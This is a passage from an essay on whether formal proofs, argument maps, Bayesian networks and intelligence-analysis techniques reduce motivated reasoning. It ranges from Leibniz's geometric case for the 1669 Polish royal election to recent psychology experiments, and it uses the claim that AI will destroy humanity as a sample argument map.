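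The requirements also left out the possibility that a foreign king would have a foreign army behind him. Sopiński describes a secret agreement in which the elector of Brandenburg promised to support Philip William, by force if necessary, and argues that as king Philip William would have depended partly on the elector. Whether or not Leibniz knew of the agreement, it undermines the idea that a foreigner is safer for Polish freedom. The actual winner, Wiśniowiecki, also fits the argument poorly. Leibniz thought a Piast would be powerful because he would have a large family and many friends in Poland. In Sopiński's account, Wiśniowiecki appealed to the nobles partly because his character was weak and they did not expect him to become an absolute ruler.

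### A missing premise

Voisé found a gap in a proof that matters even more to the book, the proof that the good of the Polish state is the same as the good of its nobles. Leibniz argues that the nobles control the assembly because they control its votes. The assembly represents the state, so they also control the state, and its legal rights have passed to them. Those rights include the state's legal "person", by which he means its standing as a single body that can hold rights. He infers that the state's person has passed into that of the nobles, and that what is good for one is good for the other.

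Voisé says Leibniz needs an unstated premise to fill the gap: when one person has power over another, their interests coincide. Voisé calls this premise dubious at the least. A guardian may have legal power over an orphan and her property, but what enriches the guardian is not necessarily good for the orphan. Most people in Poland were not nobles, and their position was much like the orphan's.

This mistake suited everyone involved. Voisé describes the conclusion as one of the favourite ideas of the Polish nobility, whose votes Philip William needed, so the nobles had little reason to question the proof. The missing premise was found only when a historian with no stake in the election wrote out the syllogisms in full, with help from a professor of logic.

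### Was it only propaganda?

Voisé thinks Leibniz wanted to show how people could reason about politics in general, not just to support Philip William. Leibniz's title puts "specimen of political demonstrations" first and the election second, and his foreword complains that people have exact proofs about how a clock works but only speeches about the welfare of nations. He read widely in Polish history for the book. A Polish translation came out in Paris in 1843, long after Philip William's candidacy had stopped mattering, as a guide for Poland's divided exiles.

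Some of the reasoning deserves this respect. In one proof Leibniz argues that anything shameful is dangerous. He defines honour as a reputation for power, a definition Thomas Hobbes also used. Shame lowers this reputation, so other people think they can harm you easily and become more willing to try. The word "anything" is too strong, but the proof is a short and quite modern account of why states care about looking weak. The argument has nothing to do with Philip William, so a reader who opposed him could have accepted it.

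The German anthology that reprints Proposition LX, however, introduces the passage as sarcasm. The proofs are strange enough to be sarcastic, but Ritter notes that from 1694 onwards Leibniz repeatedly boasted of the book in letters, which would be surprising if he had written it as a joke. Ritter thinks the book was the first attempt to treat a purely political subject strictly in the manner of a mathematics textbook, and that it shows how unbearable such an attempt is.

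Knowing the conclusion in advance doesn't discredit a proof. Mathematicians often believe a theorem before they can prove it, and Voisé cites the view that a demonstration always presupposes a truth its author already knows in some sense. But a mathematician who can't find a proof may give up the theorem, whereas Leibniz could hardly have told Boineburg in March that the propositions favoured Lorraine. Companies that write safety cases for their own AI systems have a similar difficulty reporting an unwelcome conclusion.

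Some direct evidence also suggests that the form did not change Leibniz's mind. Ritter found that the book's main ideas and long passages of its text come from earlier campaign papers, some of which he attributes to Leibniz. Leibniz therefore seems to have arranged in geometrical order a case that he and Boineburg had already made, rather than discovering his main arguments by working through sixty propositions.

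### "Let us calculate"

Leibniz never gave up the hope behind the book. In the 1680s he imagined that philosophers would one day settle their disagreements like accountants. They would sit down with pens and tablets, call in a friend as a witness if they wished, and say "let us calculate".

Sopiński connects this hope with Ramon Llull, a medieval philosopher who built a device of rotating discs marked with concepts such as goodness and truth. Llull wanted Christians and Muslims to be able to accept an answer that came from the device rather than from either side. On this reading, the device was meant to limit the effect of the disputants' prejudices, so Llull and Leibniz were early believers that formal methods can restrain motivated reasoning.

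Leibniz's version required a universal language in which every complex concept is built from simple ones, which he called the "alphabet of human thoughts". In 1679 he tried representing concepts as numbers. If "animal" is 2 and "rational" is 3, then "human", meaning rational animal, is 2 × 3 = 6. He could then check the statement "all humans are animals" by dividing 6 by 2. The division leaves no remainder, so the statement is true.

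Now suppose that "dangerous to freedom" is 5. Leibniz could give "Piast" the number 30, which is 6 × 5, and anyone who did the division would confirm that a Piast is dangerous to freedom. A supporter of Wiśniowiecki could give "Piast" the number 42, which is 6 × 7, and get the opposite answer. They would agree about the arithmetic but disagree about which number is right for "Piast", and calculation cannot settle that unless they already agree on what the concept contains. Kant's objection that philosophers can never be sure an analysis is complete applies here.

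Even perfect definitions would not have settled the election. Leibniz promised only that people could calculate whatever reason can establish from the available data, and the voters lacked data on how each candidate would behave as king, so they would have needed probabilities. Voisé says that Leibniz at first thought of deriving these by reasoning alone. In 1703 the mathematician Jacob Bernoulli explained to him how to estimate them from experience, but Leibniz did not concede the point until about 1714. The voters would also have had to agree on what "useful" meant, including whether the peasants' interests counted.

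Logicians have since built much of the calculating part, including the programs that checked Gödel's argument for the existence of God. The sides in a dispute still have to agree on the axioms, which was the hard part in 1669.

### Hobbes on interest, and Hobbes on circles

In chapter 11 of *Leviathan* (1651), Hobbes, whom the young Leibniz admired, says that people dispute endlessly about right and wrong but not about lines and figures, because the truth about lines and figures "crosses no man's ambition, profit, or lust". He thought that if the theorem that a triangle's angles add up to two right angles had threatened the interests of powerful men, they would have burned the geometry books.

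Leibniz thought political writers could reach certainty by copying the geometers' method. On Hobbes's account, geometers avoid disputes at least partly because nobody minds how their proofs come out. If Hobbes was right, Leibniz's plan rested partly on a misunderstanding, because people still care who wins an election when the arguments are written as proofs.

Hobbes then became an example of his own point when he claimed in *De Corpore* (1655) to have squared the circle, that is, to have found a way to construct a square with exactly the same area as a given circle using only a straightedge and compass. Mathematicians proved in 1882 that this is impossible. Voisé quotes a remark from the same book that people learn true logic much faster from mathematicians' proofs than from logicians' rules.

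John Wallis, professor of geometry at Oxford, published a refutation within months. He and Hobbes argued for more than twenty years, while Hobbes produced new constructions that also failed. When his results conflicted with Pythagoras's theorem, Hobbes decided that the theorem was wrong. This was logically consistent, since a contradiction forces a person to give up some belief, but logic does not determine which one. Almost anyone without a stake would have given up Hobbes's construction.

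Wallis had a stake in the dispute too. He told the Dutch scientist Christiaan Huygens that Hobbes was attacking the universities and the clergy, and that a mathematician ought to show how little Hobbes understood of the mathematics that gave him his confidence. Wallis's objections were still correct, and other mathematicians could verify them without trusting him. Hobbes did not admit his errors, even though the geometrical form made them easy for others to find.

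### Pascal's two routes to belief

The mathematician Blaise Pascal described the same difficulty from the reader's side. In *On the Art of Persuasion*, written in the late 1650s, he says that beliefs enter the mind through the understanding and through the will. He argues that people ought to believe only what has been demonstrated to them, but usually believe what they find attractive. He thought it uncertain whether people would believe a conclusion they disliked when it followed from premises they accepted.

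Pascal recommends the geometer's rules for persuading the understanding. Writers should define every unclear term, use only perfectly evident axioms, and mentally replace each defined term with its definition to check that its meaning has not shifted. The last rule exposes a flaw in another of Leibniz's proofs of Proposition LX. Leibniz argues that an inhabitant of a country is its nearest neighbour, that the nearest neighbour is the most powerful, and that a Piast is therefore the most dangerous to freedom. If "neighbour" means a foreign ruler just across the border, the claim about power is sensible, but an inhabitant is not a neighbour. If it means anyone who lives close by, an inhabitant is a neighbour, but the claim about power fails because most such neighbours, such as farmhands, have little power.

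Pascal thought that persuading people takes as much skill in pleasing them as in convincing them, but he gave no rules for pleasing. He said that pleasing was far more useful than convincing, but also far harder, and that it was beyond him because tastes differ between people and change from moment to moment in the same person.

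## Experiments with political syllogisms

Pascal doubted that people would believe a conclusion they disliked, even when it followed from premises they accepted. Psychologists have since given liberals and conservatives an easier task. Participants read syllogisms (short arguments with two premises and a conclusion) about politics and judge only whether the conclusion follows, without having to accept it or the premises. If stating the premises separately helps readers set their politics aside, it should help them in this task.

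### An argument about marijuana

Gampa, Wojcik and colleagues (2019), in *(Ideo)Logical Reasoning*, ran three studies of this kind. One argument from the first study goes roughly like this:

1. All dangerous drugs should be illegal.
2. Marijuana is a dangerous drug.
3. Therefore, marijuana should be illegal.

The argument is valid. Someone who thinks marijuana is harmless should reject premise 2 but still answer that 3 follows, because the instructions told participants to assume that the premises were true. Gampa and colleagues call such arguments "sound", where logicians would say "valid". They even use the word for an argument that cigarettes are healthy because everything made of plants is healthy, though that premise is obviously false.

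In Study 1, 924 visitors to a psychology website judged 16 arguments each. Half the arguments were valid. Half had conclusions that suit liberals, such as that abortion is not murder, and half had conclusions that suit conservatives, such as that tax increases harm the economy. Participants got 73% of their judgments right, when guessing would have given 50%. The odds that they accepted an argument were 8.59 times higher if it was valid.

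Readers' politics also mattered, with an odds ratio of 1.49 for the interaction between the reader's ideology and the argument's. If moderates accepted liberal and conservative conclusions equally often, then for someone one unit more conservative on the researchers' measure, the odds of accepting a conservative conclusion would be 1.49 times the odds of accepting a liberal one. If that person accepted half of the liberal conclusions, they would accept about 60% of the conservative ones (1.49 / 2.49 ≈ 0.60). Gampa and colleagues describe their effects as modest, which seems fair.

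### Logic lessons and conversational wording

Study 2 had 1,489 participants from another research website and began with a short lesson in logic. Participants judged four easy arguments, such as one inferring from Taylor's pregnancy that Taylor is a woman, and immediately learned the right answers. They then judged four political arguments in more conversational wording. In one of these, Judge Wilson believes that if a living thing isn't a person, people have the right to end its life. She also believes a fetus is a person, and concludes that nobody has the right to end its life.

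This argument is invalid. Wilson's first belief covers only things that are not persons, so both her beliefs could be true in a world where people had the right to end any life. But the mistake is natural, because "if" often means "only if" in conversation. A parent who tells a child "you can have dessert if you finish your dinner" usually means that the child can't have it otherwise. Wilson's argument is valid on that reading.

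Participants in Study 2 got only 53.0% of the judgments right despite the lesson, and they still rated arguments for their own side as more logical. Study 3 used the same political arguments with a nationally representative sample of 1,109 Americans, except that the researchers screened out moderates because of a limited budget. Accuracy was about 56%. The political effect was smaller and appeared only for arguments with conservative conclusions.

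That doesn't show that conservatives are more biased than liberals, because conservatives' agreement depended more on which set of conclusions they were rating. Their average agreement with the two sets differed by 1.48 points, while liberals' differed by only 0.39. Liberals and conservatives did equally well on a separate set of non-political arguments.

The difference between the 73% in Study 1 and the 53% in Study 2 doesn't establish that formal wording helps people reason, because the studies also differed in their participants, the number of arguments, the way people answered and whether they had a lesson first. For example, the visitors to the first website may have been better at logic. To isolate the effect of format, researchers would need to randomly assign readers to see the same argument either in ordinary prose or as separate premises, then check whether liberals and conservatives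 disagree less when the premises are separate.

A further problem is that participants in Studies 2 and 3 rated whether the claims were "logically sound". Someone who knew the textbook definition, which requires true premises, could correctly call a valid argument unsound because they rejected a premise, and the researchers would count this as an error. The lesson may have prevented some of this confusion. Study 1 is less open to this problem because participants judged whether they could derive the conclusion from the premises.

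### Paying people for correct answers

Keller, Hazelaar and colleagues (2023), in *Political ideology and environmentalism impair logical reasoning*, found a similar pattern using arguments with made-up words. The premises of one argument are that all dangers to American traditions are "pavs" and that all pavs are same-sex marriages, and its conclusion is that all same-sex marriages are dangers to those traditions. The argument is invalid, just as "all dogs are animals" doesn't imply that all animals are dogs.

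Participants had no opinions about "pavs", a meaningless word, so they had no reason to reject a premise as false. Dutilh Novaes argued that meaningless symbols can stop prior beliefs from interfering with logical reasoning. In these experiments, one meaningless word was not enough, probably because people still cared about what the conclusion meant.

In their third study, the researchers randomly offered half of 439 American participants a bonus of ten cents for each correct answer, which could almost double their pay. Participants offered the bonus averaged 16.3 correct answers out of 24, and the others averaged 15.8, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The bonus did not detectably reduce the political effect either. Keller and colleagues also found the effect in two other studies that paid for accuracy, but everyone in those studies could earn the bonus, so there was no unpaid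 group for comparison. In one of them, German students, nearly all of them environmentalists, spotted 65% of invalid arguments against environmentalism but only 48% of invalid arguments for it.

One explanation for the original results was that participants knew the right answer but gave the wrong one to show support for their side. Keller and colleagues note that paying for accuracy largely removes such answers from opinion surveys, so the failure of the bonus counts against this explanation. But a bonus can't teach participants logic, and ten cents is much less than most people in the AI debate have at stake.

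### Opponents find more flaws, including imaginary ones

Gampa and colleagues see some hope in their results, because liberals were better at spotting flawed arguments for conservative conclusions and conservatives were better at spotting flawed arguments for liberal ones. This suggests that authors should ask their opponents to check their work. The figures from the third study by Keller and colleagues show a drawback. They give the percentage of arguments that participants at the two political extremes judged correctly:

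| Participants | Valid liberal | Invalid liberal | Valid conservative | Invalid conservative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very liberal | 87% | 40% | 74% | 52% |
| Very conservative | 74% | 59% | 91% | 40% |

Very liberal participants correctly rejected 52% of the invalid conservative arguments but only 40% of the invalid liberal ones. They also wrongly rejected 26% of the valid conservative arguments, compared with 13% of the valid liberal ones. Averaged over valid and invalid arguments, they were right about 63% of the time for conservative arguments and 63.5% for liberal ones. The figures for very conservative participants were 65.5% and 66.5%. Each group contained only about 40 people, so these numbers are rough, but partisans seem to have been more suspicious of the other side's arguments without being any better at telling valid ones from invalid ones.

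Suspicious readers can still be useful if they have to say what is wrong with an argument. Leibniz disliked Spinoza's conclusion, but he gave a counterexample to a specific step, and anyone can check whether it works. The participants in these experiments only gave verdicts, so we can't learn from the results whether separating the premises helps people find a mistake or helps others dismiss a bad objection.

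### Wishes or beliefs?

A conservative may accept an invalid argument for a conservative conclusion because they want the conclusion to be true, or because they already believe it and take its truth as a sign that the argument is valid. Both are errors in a test of logic, but only the first is motivated reasoning. In the 1970s, critics raised much the same problem about the early experiments on wishful thinking.

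In some experiments, the best reasoners seem to be the most partisan. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand revived an alternative explanation for this result in *Rethinking the link between cognitive sophistication and politically motivated reasoning*. As Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) summarise it in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, good reasoners may rely more heavily on their existing beliefs about a topic, rather than on loyalty to their political group. Since liberals and conservatives believe different things, an experiment that records only their politics can't distinguish the two explanations.

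Some of the best evidence that belief alone can produce the effect comes from the non-political arguments that Keller and colleagues used for comparison. Some of these had conclusions about whether steel hammers are hard or soft, a question in which participants presumably had no emotional stake. In their third study, participants correctly accepted 92% of valid arguments with true conclusions but only 74% of those with false ones. They correctly rejected 67% of invalid arguments with false conclusions but only 40% of those with true ones. These gaps of 18 and 27 points are at least as large as the gaps between liberal and conservative arguments in the table above.

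This means that researchers need more than a political gap to demonstrate motivated reasoning. Wishes may still play a part in politics, though. People are surer about hammers than about health care, so one would expect belief alone to have a bigger effect in arguments about hammers.

Two other findings suggest that the bias comes from belief. Gampa and colleagues report that participants' beliefs about the specific issues accounted for the link between their politics and their judgments. In *Prior beliefs impair logical reasoning about syllogisms on sexual violence*, Aslanov, Tobar-Henríquez and Guerra (2025) gave 104 people, mostly young women, arguments that excused or condemned sexual violence. Contrary to their main prediction, participants' scores on a general test of sexism did not predict their errors. In an exploratory analysis, people who agreed with a particular conclusion were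 more likely to accept the argument for it, whether or not it was valid. However, participants rated their agreement after judging the arguments, so the arguments could have influenced the ratings.

A better test would use people who believe something they wish were false, such as that AI will destroy humanity. If they were too generous to bad arguments, the more likely explanation would be belief when the arguments were for doom and wishful thinking when they were for safety.

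### Are better reasoners more biased?

In *Ideological belief bias with political syllogisms*, Calvillo, Swan and Rutchick (2020) ran two experiments to test a worry that critics of formal argument sometimes raise, that clever people use logic mainly to defend what they already think. They measured participants' cognitive reflection, the tendency to override a first, intuitive answer. Conservatives accepted more conservative conclusions and liberals more liberal ones, but the effect was no bigger among more reflective participants.

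Keller and colleagues describe a similar study in Sweden by Aspernäs and colleagues (2023). Left-wing and right-wing participants both had trouble seeing flaws in arguments for their own side, especially on contentious subjects such as climate change. People who thought more analytically were generally more accurate. This may not have been true when right-wing participants judged right-wing arguments, but that result was not statistically significant.

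The most famous evidence for the worry comes from numbers rather than syllogisms. Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*, gave people invented data about whether banning concealed handguns reduces crime. Yu and Opfer (2024), in *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data*, reproduce one version:

| | Crime rose | Crime fell |
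|---|---|---|
| Cities with a ban | 223 | 75 |
| Cities without a ban | 107 | 21 |

The table has more cities with a ban than without one, so the right comparison is between proportions. Crime rose in about 75% of the cities with a ban (223 / 298) and about 84% of the cities without one (107 / 128), so cities with a ban did better. The ban looks harmful if you compare only the counts, because 223 is much bigger than 107. Other participants saw the same table with the column labels swapped, which reverses the answer, or with the numbers presented as results for a skin cream.

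More numerate people did much better on the skin cream problem. On gun control, their skill helped when the right answer suited their politics, but not when it didn't, so the political gap was widest among the most numerate. Kahan attributes this to what he calls motivated numeracy, in which people use their skill selectively. A numerate liberal who sees 223 and 107 might dislike the obvious answer, check it and find the mistake, while a numerate conservative might be satisfied and stop. If this were generally true, it would count against formal presentation, because the people best able to check an argument would also be the best at protecting their own side.

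Later tests have mostly gone against the claim about skill. An Australian team replicated the result, according to Stagnaro and colleagues, but several other teams failed to. Persson, Andersson and colleagues (2021) tested 3,000 people in *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* and, according to Yu and Opfer, found no general interaction between ideology and numeracy. Stagnaro and colleagues class that study as mixed rather than as a failure. Connor, Sullivan and colleagues (2019) gave 746 Western Europeans questions about immigration in *Motivated Numeracy and Active Reasoning* and did not find more polarisation among the most numerate.

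Kahan and Peters objected that the failed replications may have relied on small, unrepresentative samples. Stagnaro and colleagues therefore recruited 2,355 people from a panel designed to represent the American population, after confirming with one of the original researchers that the panel was good enough. They used the numbers from the original study and covered five topics, including gun control. Numeracy improved accuracy by almost exactly the same amount whether or not the right answer suited the participant's politics. On gun control, the political gap was 19 percentage points among less numerate people and only 2 points among more numerate people. Kahan had found the opposite pattern, although the difference between the two groups in this study could be due to chance.

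Political bias persisted. Participants were 9.3 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the right answer suited their political identity, and the advantage was still 8.1 points after the researchers controlled for prior beliefs about the topic. They take this as evidence for some kind of motivated processing, and it is better evidence than the syllogism studies provide. However, surveys measure beliefs imperfectly, so the remaining advantage may reflect beliefs that the survey missed.

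### Making the right answer easier to see

Researchers have also used Kahan's problem to test whether a different presentation reduces bias. In *Overcoming ideology-consistent biases*, Gustafsson, Lindholm and colleagues (2025) asked people in the UK whether invented data showed that looser rules for Muslim prayer rooms had increased support for Islamic extremism in German towns. Participants first saw the data in a plain table, then saw the table again with help.

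In the first experiment, the researchers helped participants with a written explanation that worked out all the percentages. Accuracy rose from 53% to 63% among the 323 people with the highest and lowest scores for right-wing authoritarianism, but the explanation didn't significantly reduce their political bias. In the second experiment, the researchers put the percentages directly into the table, and the bias fell substantially. Participants had the same percentages in both experiments, so the researchers suspect that many people in the first skipped the explanation. Nobody saw the plain table twice, so some of the improvement might have come from having a second try.

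Yu and Opfer compared tables with number lines, which show each proportion as part of a bar. Among 1,000 Americans, 56% answered correctly with number lines and 43% with tables. But number lines helped just as much on the skin cream question as on the gun control question, so there is no sign that they worked by reducing political bias.

In an exploratory analysis, Yu and Opfer also found that numeracy helped more when the data agreed with a participant's prior attitude, even for the skin cream. This would support the idea that ordinary beliefs, rather than political loyalties, cause the bias. But the result needs replicating, because more numerate participants did worse in two of the four versions of the problem, which is hard to explain.

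These experiments concern tables, and an argument about AI risk has no equivalent of a percentage that settles the question. Still, the contrast between the two British experiments gives reason to doubt that a long list of premises would restrain bias. Such a list may be more like the written explanation than the improved table, in that it contains everything a reader needs but helps only those willing to work through it.

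## Argument maps and structured analysis put to the test

A long list of premises is easier to work through as a diagram. In an argument map, each box contains one claim, and lines connect it to the claims it supports or opposes. *Using argument mapping to improve critical thinking skills* (2015) traces the technique to the nineteenth century, although it became popular only recently, mainly as a way to teach students to reason.

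### An argument about AI, drawn as a map

The argument that AI systems will destroy humanity looks like this as a map, with some support for its second premise and one objection:

- AI systems will destroy humanity.
  - *Because* AI systems will become extremely powerful,
  - *and* if AI systems become extremely powerful, they will destroy humanity.
    - *Because* their goals will conflict with human goals,
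    - *and* (unstated) a much stronger party destroys those whose goals conflict with its own.
      - *However*, states have conflicting goals too, and that alone does not lead them to destroy humanity.

*Improving analytical reasoning and argument understanding* (Cullen, Fan and colleagues, 2018) explains how to draw such a map. A green bracket marked "because" joins premises that support a conclusion only when combined, as both pairs do here. Independent reasons get separate brackets. A red bracket marked "however" attaches an objection to the claim it attacks, and a dashed border marks an unstated premise.

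Drawing the lower pair should expose a missing premise, because the mapper has to ask how a conflict of goals leads to destruction. The brackets should also stop people from miscounting reasons. Refuting one premise of a pair defeats the whole reason, but refuting one of two independent reasons leaves the other intact. The map also shows which claims an objection leaves unchallenged. For example, the comparison with states gives no reason to doubt that AI systems will become powerful.

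An argument map doesn't show whether its claims are true or whether the mapper left out a good objection. Someone who badly wants the conclusion to be false could add ten weak objections without breaking any rules.

Argument maps might improve people's reasoning without reducing their bias. Suppose a student correctly judges 70% of arguments for her own side and 60% of arguments for the other side, and after a course in mapping these figures rise to 85% and 75%. She is much better at judging arguments, but the gap in favour of her own side is still ten percentage points. An experiment has to measure that gap to find out whether maps restrain motivated reasoning. Even then, as the experiments with syllogisms showed, the gap may come from ordinary beliefs rather than motivation.

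### A seminar at Princeton

At Princeton University, 105 first-year students took a 12-week seminar on mapping arguments between 2013 and 2017. They worked in groups of two or three on excerpts from philosophy papers, spent about five and a half hours a week on problem sets, and received individual feedback. Cullen and colleagues tested them at the beginning and end of term with logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and gave the same tests to 56 first-year students who did not take the seminar.

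The seminar students answered an average of 2.6 more questions correctly at the end of term than at the start, and the others 0.5 more. The difference between these gains was about 0.7 standard deviations (d = 0.71, 95% confidence interval 0.37 to 1.04). If the gains followed a bell curve, about three-quarters of the seminar students improved more than the average student in the comparison group. But the seminar students had started about one and a half questions behind, and people with low scores tend to improve more on a second test. Adjusting for this reduced the seminar's advantage from about 2.1 questions to 1.5, which is still a clear benefit.

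The researchers also compared essays by 15 seminar students with essays by 44 students from a philosophy lecture course, who had the same readings and topics. A grader who did not know which students had taken the seminar gave the seminar students' essays higher marks for structure, accuracy and understanding (d = 0.87). The sample was small, so the confidence interval is wide, from 0.26 to 1.48.

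The university did not assign students to the seminar at random. For the LSAT comparison, the researchers mainly recruited students who had wanted a place but didn't get one, which is better than recruiting students with no interest in the subject. The two groups also had similar intended majors and test scores. But whatever helped some applicants get into the seminar may also have helped them improve.

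A bigger problem is that the comparison students had no special training in analysing arguments. The seminar students spent hours each week analysing arguments and receiving feedback, and that practice alone may explain their improvement. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge this and describe follow-up experiments that compare diagrams with matched prose descriptions. To test whether maps work better than numbered premises, researchers would need a second group that receives the same texts, hours and feedback but lists premises instead of drawing maps.

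The study measured reasoning skill through LSAT scores and essay grades. One of the seminar's texts was Judith Jarvis Thomson's "A Defense of Abortion", and many students presumably had strong views on the subject, but these measures can't show whether they became fairer to the side they disagreed with.

### Adding probabilities

A Bayesian network is a diagram of uncertain facts, with arrows showing which facts influence which others. Its author gives the probability of each fact for every combination of the facts that influence it, and software then calculates how new evidence changes the other probabilities. *BARD* (Nicholson, Korb and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with Sam, a swimmer who fails a drug test.

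About 1% of swimmers in the example take performance-enhancing drugs. The test detects 95% of users and wrongly flags 2% of everyone else. Of 10,000 swimmers, 100 are users and 95 of them test positive, but so do 198 of the 9,900 others. After one positive test, the probability that Sam is a user is about 32% (95 / 293). A second positive test raises it to 96%. It then falls to 49% when her doctor confirms that Sam was taking a medicine that can trigger a positive result, because the medicine could also explain both results. People often find this kind of adjustment difficult.

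BARD (Bayesian Argumentation via Delphi) is an online system that helps groups without special training build these networks. Delphi is a method of group discussion in which people contribute anonymously, so that confident or senior members have less influence. BARD's users must also attempt each step alone before they can see anyone else's work.

In *Individuals vs. BARD*, Korb, Nyberg and colleagues (2020) randomly assigned 198 people to 25 teams using BARD and 58 people to work alone with Google's office software. Over five weeks, both groups worked on three probability problems, one about a cyberattack. The teams earned about 41% of the available marks and the individuals 17%. On the second part of one problem, the teams averaged 9.8 out of 16 and the individuals 2.8. The teams' advantage on the three problems ranged from 1.4 to 2.2 standard deviations of the individuals' scores. For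 comparison, Korb and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which a one-semester course in argument mapping improved critical thinking scores by about 0.6 standard deviations at best.

These are huge effects, but the experiment compared teams using BARD with individuals who had neither BARD nor teammates. There were no teams without BARD, so we can't tell how much of the benefit came from the networks. An earlier experiment, *Widening Access to Bayesian Problem Solving*, gives some reason to think the networks help. Its participants used BARD on their own and, according to Korb and colleagues, outperformed the comparison group by 0.8 standard deviations.

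About half the participants in the team experiment dropped out, at similar rates in both conditions. The researchers who ran the experiment had developed BARD. The US intelligence community's research agency, which funded BARD, planned an independent test, but so many volunteers dropped out that the test produced no usable results.

This experiment measured reasoning skill too. The participants had no obvious stake in the answers. The problems also supplied all the probabilities they needed, whereas nobody can look up the probability that an AI system will seek power. Korb and colleagues compare a Bayesian network to a calculator because it works out what follows from the beliefs people enter. They acknowledge that it may not help someone who is overconfident about those initial probabilities.

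For example, Sam's coach might insist that only one in a thousand of his swimmers takes drugs, and enter 0.1% instead of 1%. After two positive tests, the network would then give a probability of 69% instead of 96%, with no error in the calculation. The coach's wishes would have affected the result as much as they could have in conversation. But the network lets a critic see the 0.1% and ask where it came from.

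### Counting only the evidence against

Intelligence agencies have a method aimed at bias itself. Richards Heuer, who developed techniques for US intelligence analysts, designed Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) to reduce confirmation bias. American and British government handbooks both include it. The main steps are:

1. Draw a table with every hypothesis as a column and every piece of evidence as a row.
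2. Go along each row and rate how consistent the evidence is with each hypothesis, from −2 (highly inconsistent) to +2 (highly consistent).
3. Remove evidence that doesn't help distinguish between the hypotheses.
4. Add up only the negative ratings for each hypothesis. The one with the total closest to zero is the most likely.
5. Check whether the conclusion depends on a few critical items, and list future observations that would support or undermine it.

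Suppose a company wants to know which of two employees leaked a memo to a reporter:

| Evidence | Anna leaked it | Ben leaked it |
|---|---|---|
| Anna phoned the reporter that week | +2 | 0 |
| Anna had threatened to go public | +2 | 0 |
| Anna opened the memo an hour before the leak | +2 | 0 |
| The source knew the memo well; Anna wrote it and Ben had read it | +2 | +1 |
| The source wrote in French; Anna speaks none and Ben speaks a little | −2 | −1 |
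| **Total of the negative ratings** | **−2** | **−1** |

According to ACH, Ben is the more likely source, but most people would suspect Anna, who could easily have asked a friend to translate. The story is invented, but the ratings come from an example in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) that shows how much information ACH discards.

The rule ignores positive ratings because confirmation bias can inflate the supporting evidence, and leaving them out removes some of that effect. Mandel and colleagues suspect that the rule also comes from misapplying Karl Popper's philosophy of science. Although one black swan refutes the claim that all swans are white, a claim about who leaked a memo is rarely refuted by one fact that counts against it.

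A defender of ACH could say that the table is badly filled in. If Ben was the source, Anna's call to the reporter that week would be a strange coincidence, so the call should count against the hypothesis that he was. This is a good reply, but ACH does not define "consistent" clearly enough to require that rating, so an analyst who wants to blame Ben can enter a zero and still follow the instructions.

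Small differences in ratings can also reverse the result. Mandel and colleagues imagine three analysts who agree that five items count mildly against hypothesis A and that three items count more strongly against hypothesis B. All three give A a total of −5. An analyst who rates each item against B as −2 gets −6 for B and prefers A. Another uses two ratings of −2 and one of −1, which makes a tie, and a third uses −1 throughout and prefers B. (Mandel and colleagues print the first and last of these preferences the wrong way round, a slip that anyone can catch by adding up the ratings.)

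### Fifty analysts and four tribes

Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, randomly assigned 50 British intelligence analysts either to learn and use ACH or to use whatever approach they liked. Mandel and colleagues report different results from the same 50 people, so the two papers don't independently confirm each other.

The analysts had to work out which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to. They knew each tribe's share of the population and how common 12 features, such as speaking a particular language, were in each tribe. If the features are treated as independent, the man had a 46% chance of belonging to the Conda tribe, 31% for the Dengo, 15% for the Bango and 8% for the Acanda.

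| | Used ACH | Own approach |
|---|---|---|
| Considered how well the evidence distinguished the tribes | 80% | 32% |
| Checked whether changing an assumption would change the answer | 60% | 4% |
| Used the tribes' shares of the population | 12% | 52% |
| Chose the right tribe | 36% | 33% |
| Average error in their probabilities (0 is perfect) | 0.26 | 0.21 |

The analysts who did not use ACH had a lower average error (d = 0.43), but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.14). Random answers would have produced an error of 0.33, so neither group did well. On average, the ACH group's probabilities for the four tribes added up to 177% and the other group's to 154%, instead of 100%.

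ACH gives no instructions for using population shares, which were crucial in this task. An analyst who interpreted all 12 features perfectly but ignored the shares would give the Acanda a 36% chance and the Conda 33%. But the Acanda were the least likely tribe, because they made up only 5% of the population. Ignoring the shares can't fully explain the poor results, though, because the other analysts used them much more often and were hardly any more accurate.

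Most analysts in the ACH group also broke its central rule, which is to judge hypotheses only by the evidence inconsistent with them. Only 5 of the 25 followed it, while 19 also counted supporting evidence, which was sensible given what the rule does in Anna's case. The experiment therefore shows how ACH works when analysts use it after half a day's training, but doesn't show how it would work if they followed every step.

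ACH did seem to help analysts judge how useful each feature was. The ACH group's ratings had an average correlation of 0.68 with the true values, compared with 0.17 without ACH. But analysts in the ACH group who rated the features accurately did not give noticeably better probabilities. Mandel and colleagues speculate that working along the rows keeps analysts focused on the evidence, but that the counting rule then gives them a poor way to combine it.

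Simple arithmetic on the analysts' answers helped more. The researchers adjusted each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100% and then averaged them across analysts, which reduced the error by 61%, from 0.23 to 0.09. Averaging reduced the error in randomly generated answers by a similar amount, so the improvement did not come entirely from the analysts' combined knowledge. But averaging the analysts' answers also improved the ranking of the tribes, which averaging random answers did not.

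### Did ACH reduce confirmation bias?

Dhami and colleagues looked for five signs of confirmation bias and got mixed results. The ACH group was more likely to rate evidence as inconsistent with a hypothesis and to consider how well it distinguished the tribes. But nearly everyone in both groups considered all four tribes, and few in either relied only on supporting evidence. When ACH analysts listed future observations, they were about as likely to choose ones that would confirm their answer as ones that would contradict it.

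The instructions explain some of the ACH group's advantage. Analysts in that group had to write down each step, while the others received two blank pages and a few general questions. If someone checked an assumption mentally, that check would not appear in the results. The analysts also had no reason to care which tribe the man belonged to, so this experiment measured accuracy and some signs of confirmation bias, but not motivated reasoning.

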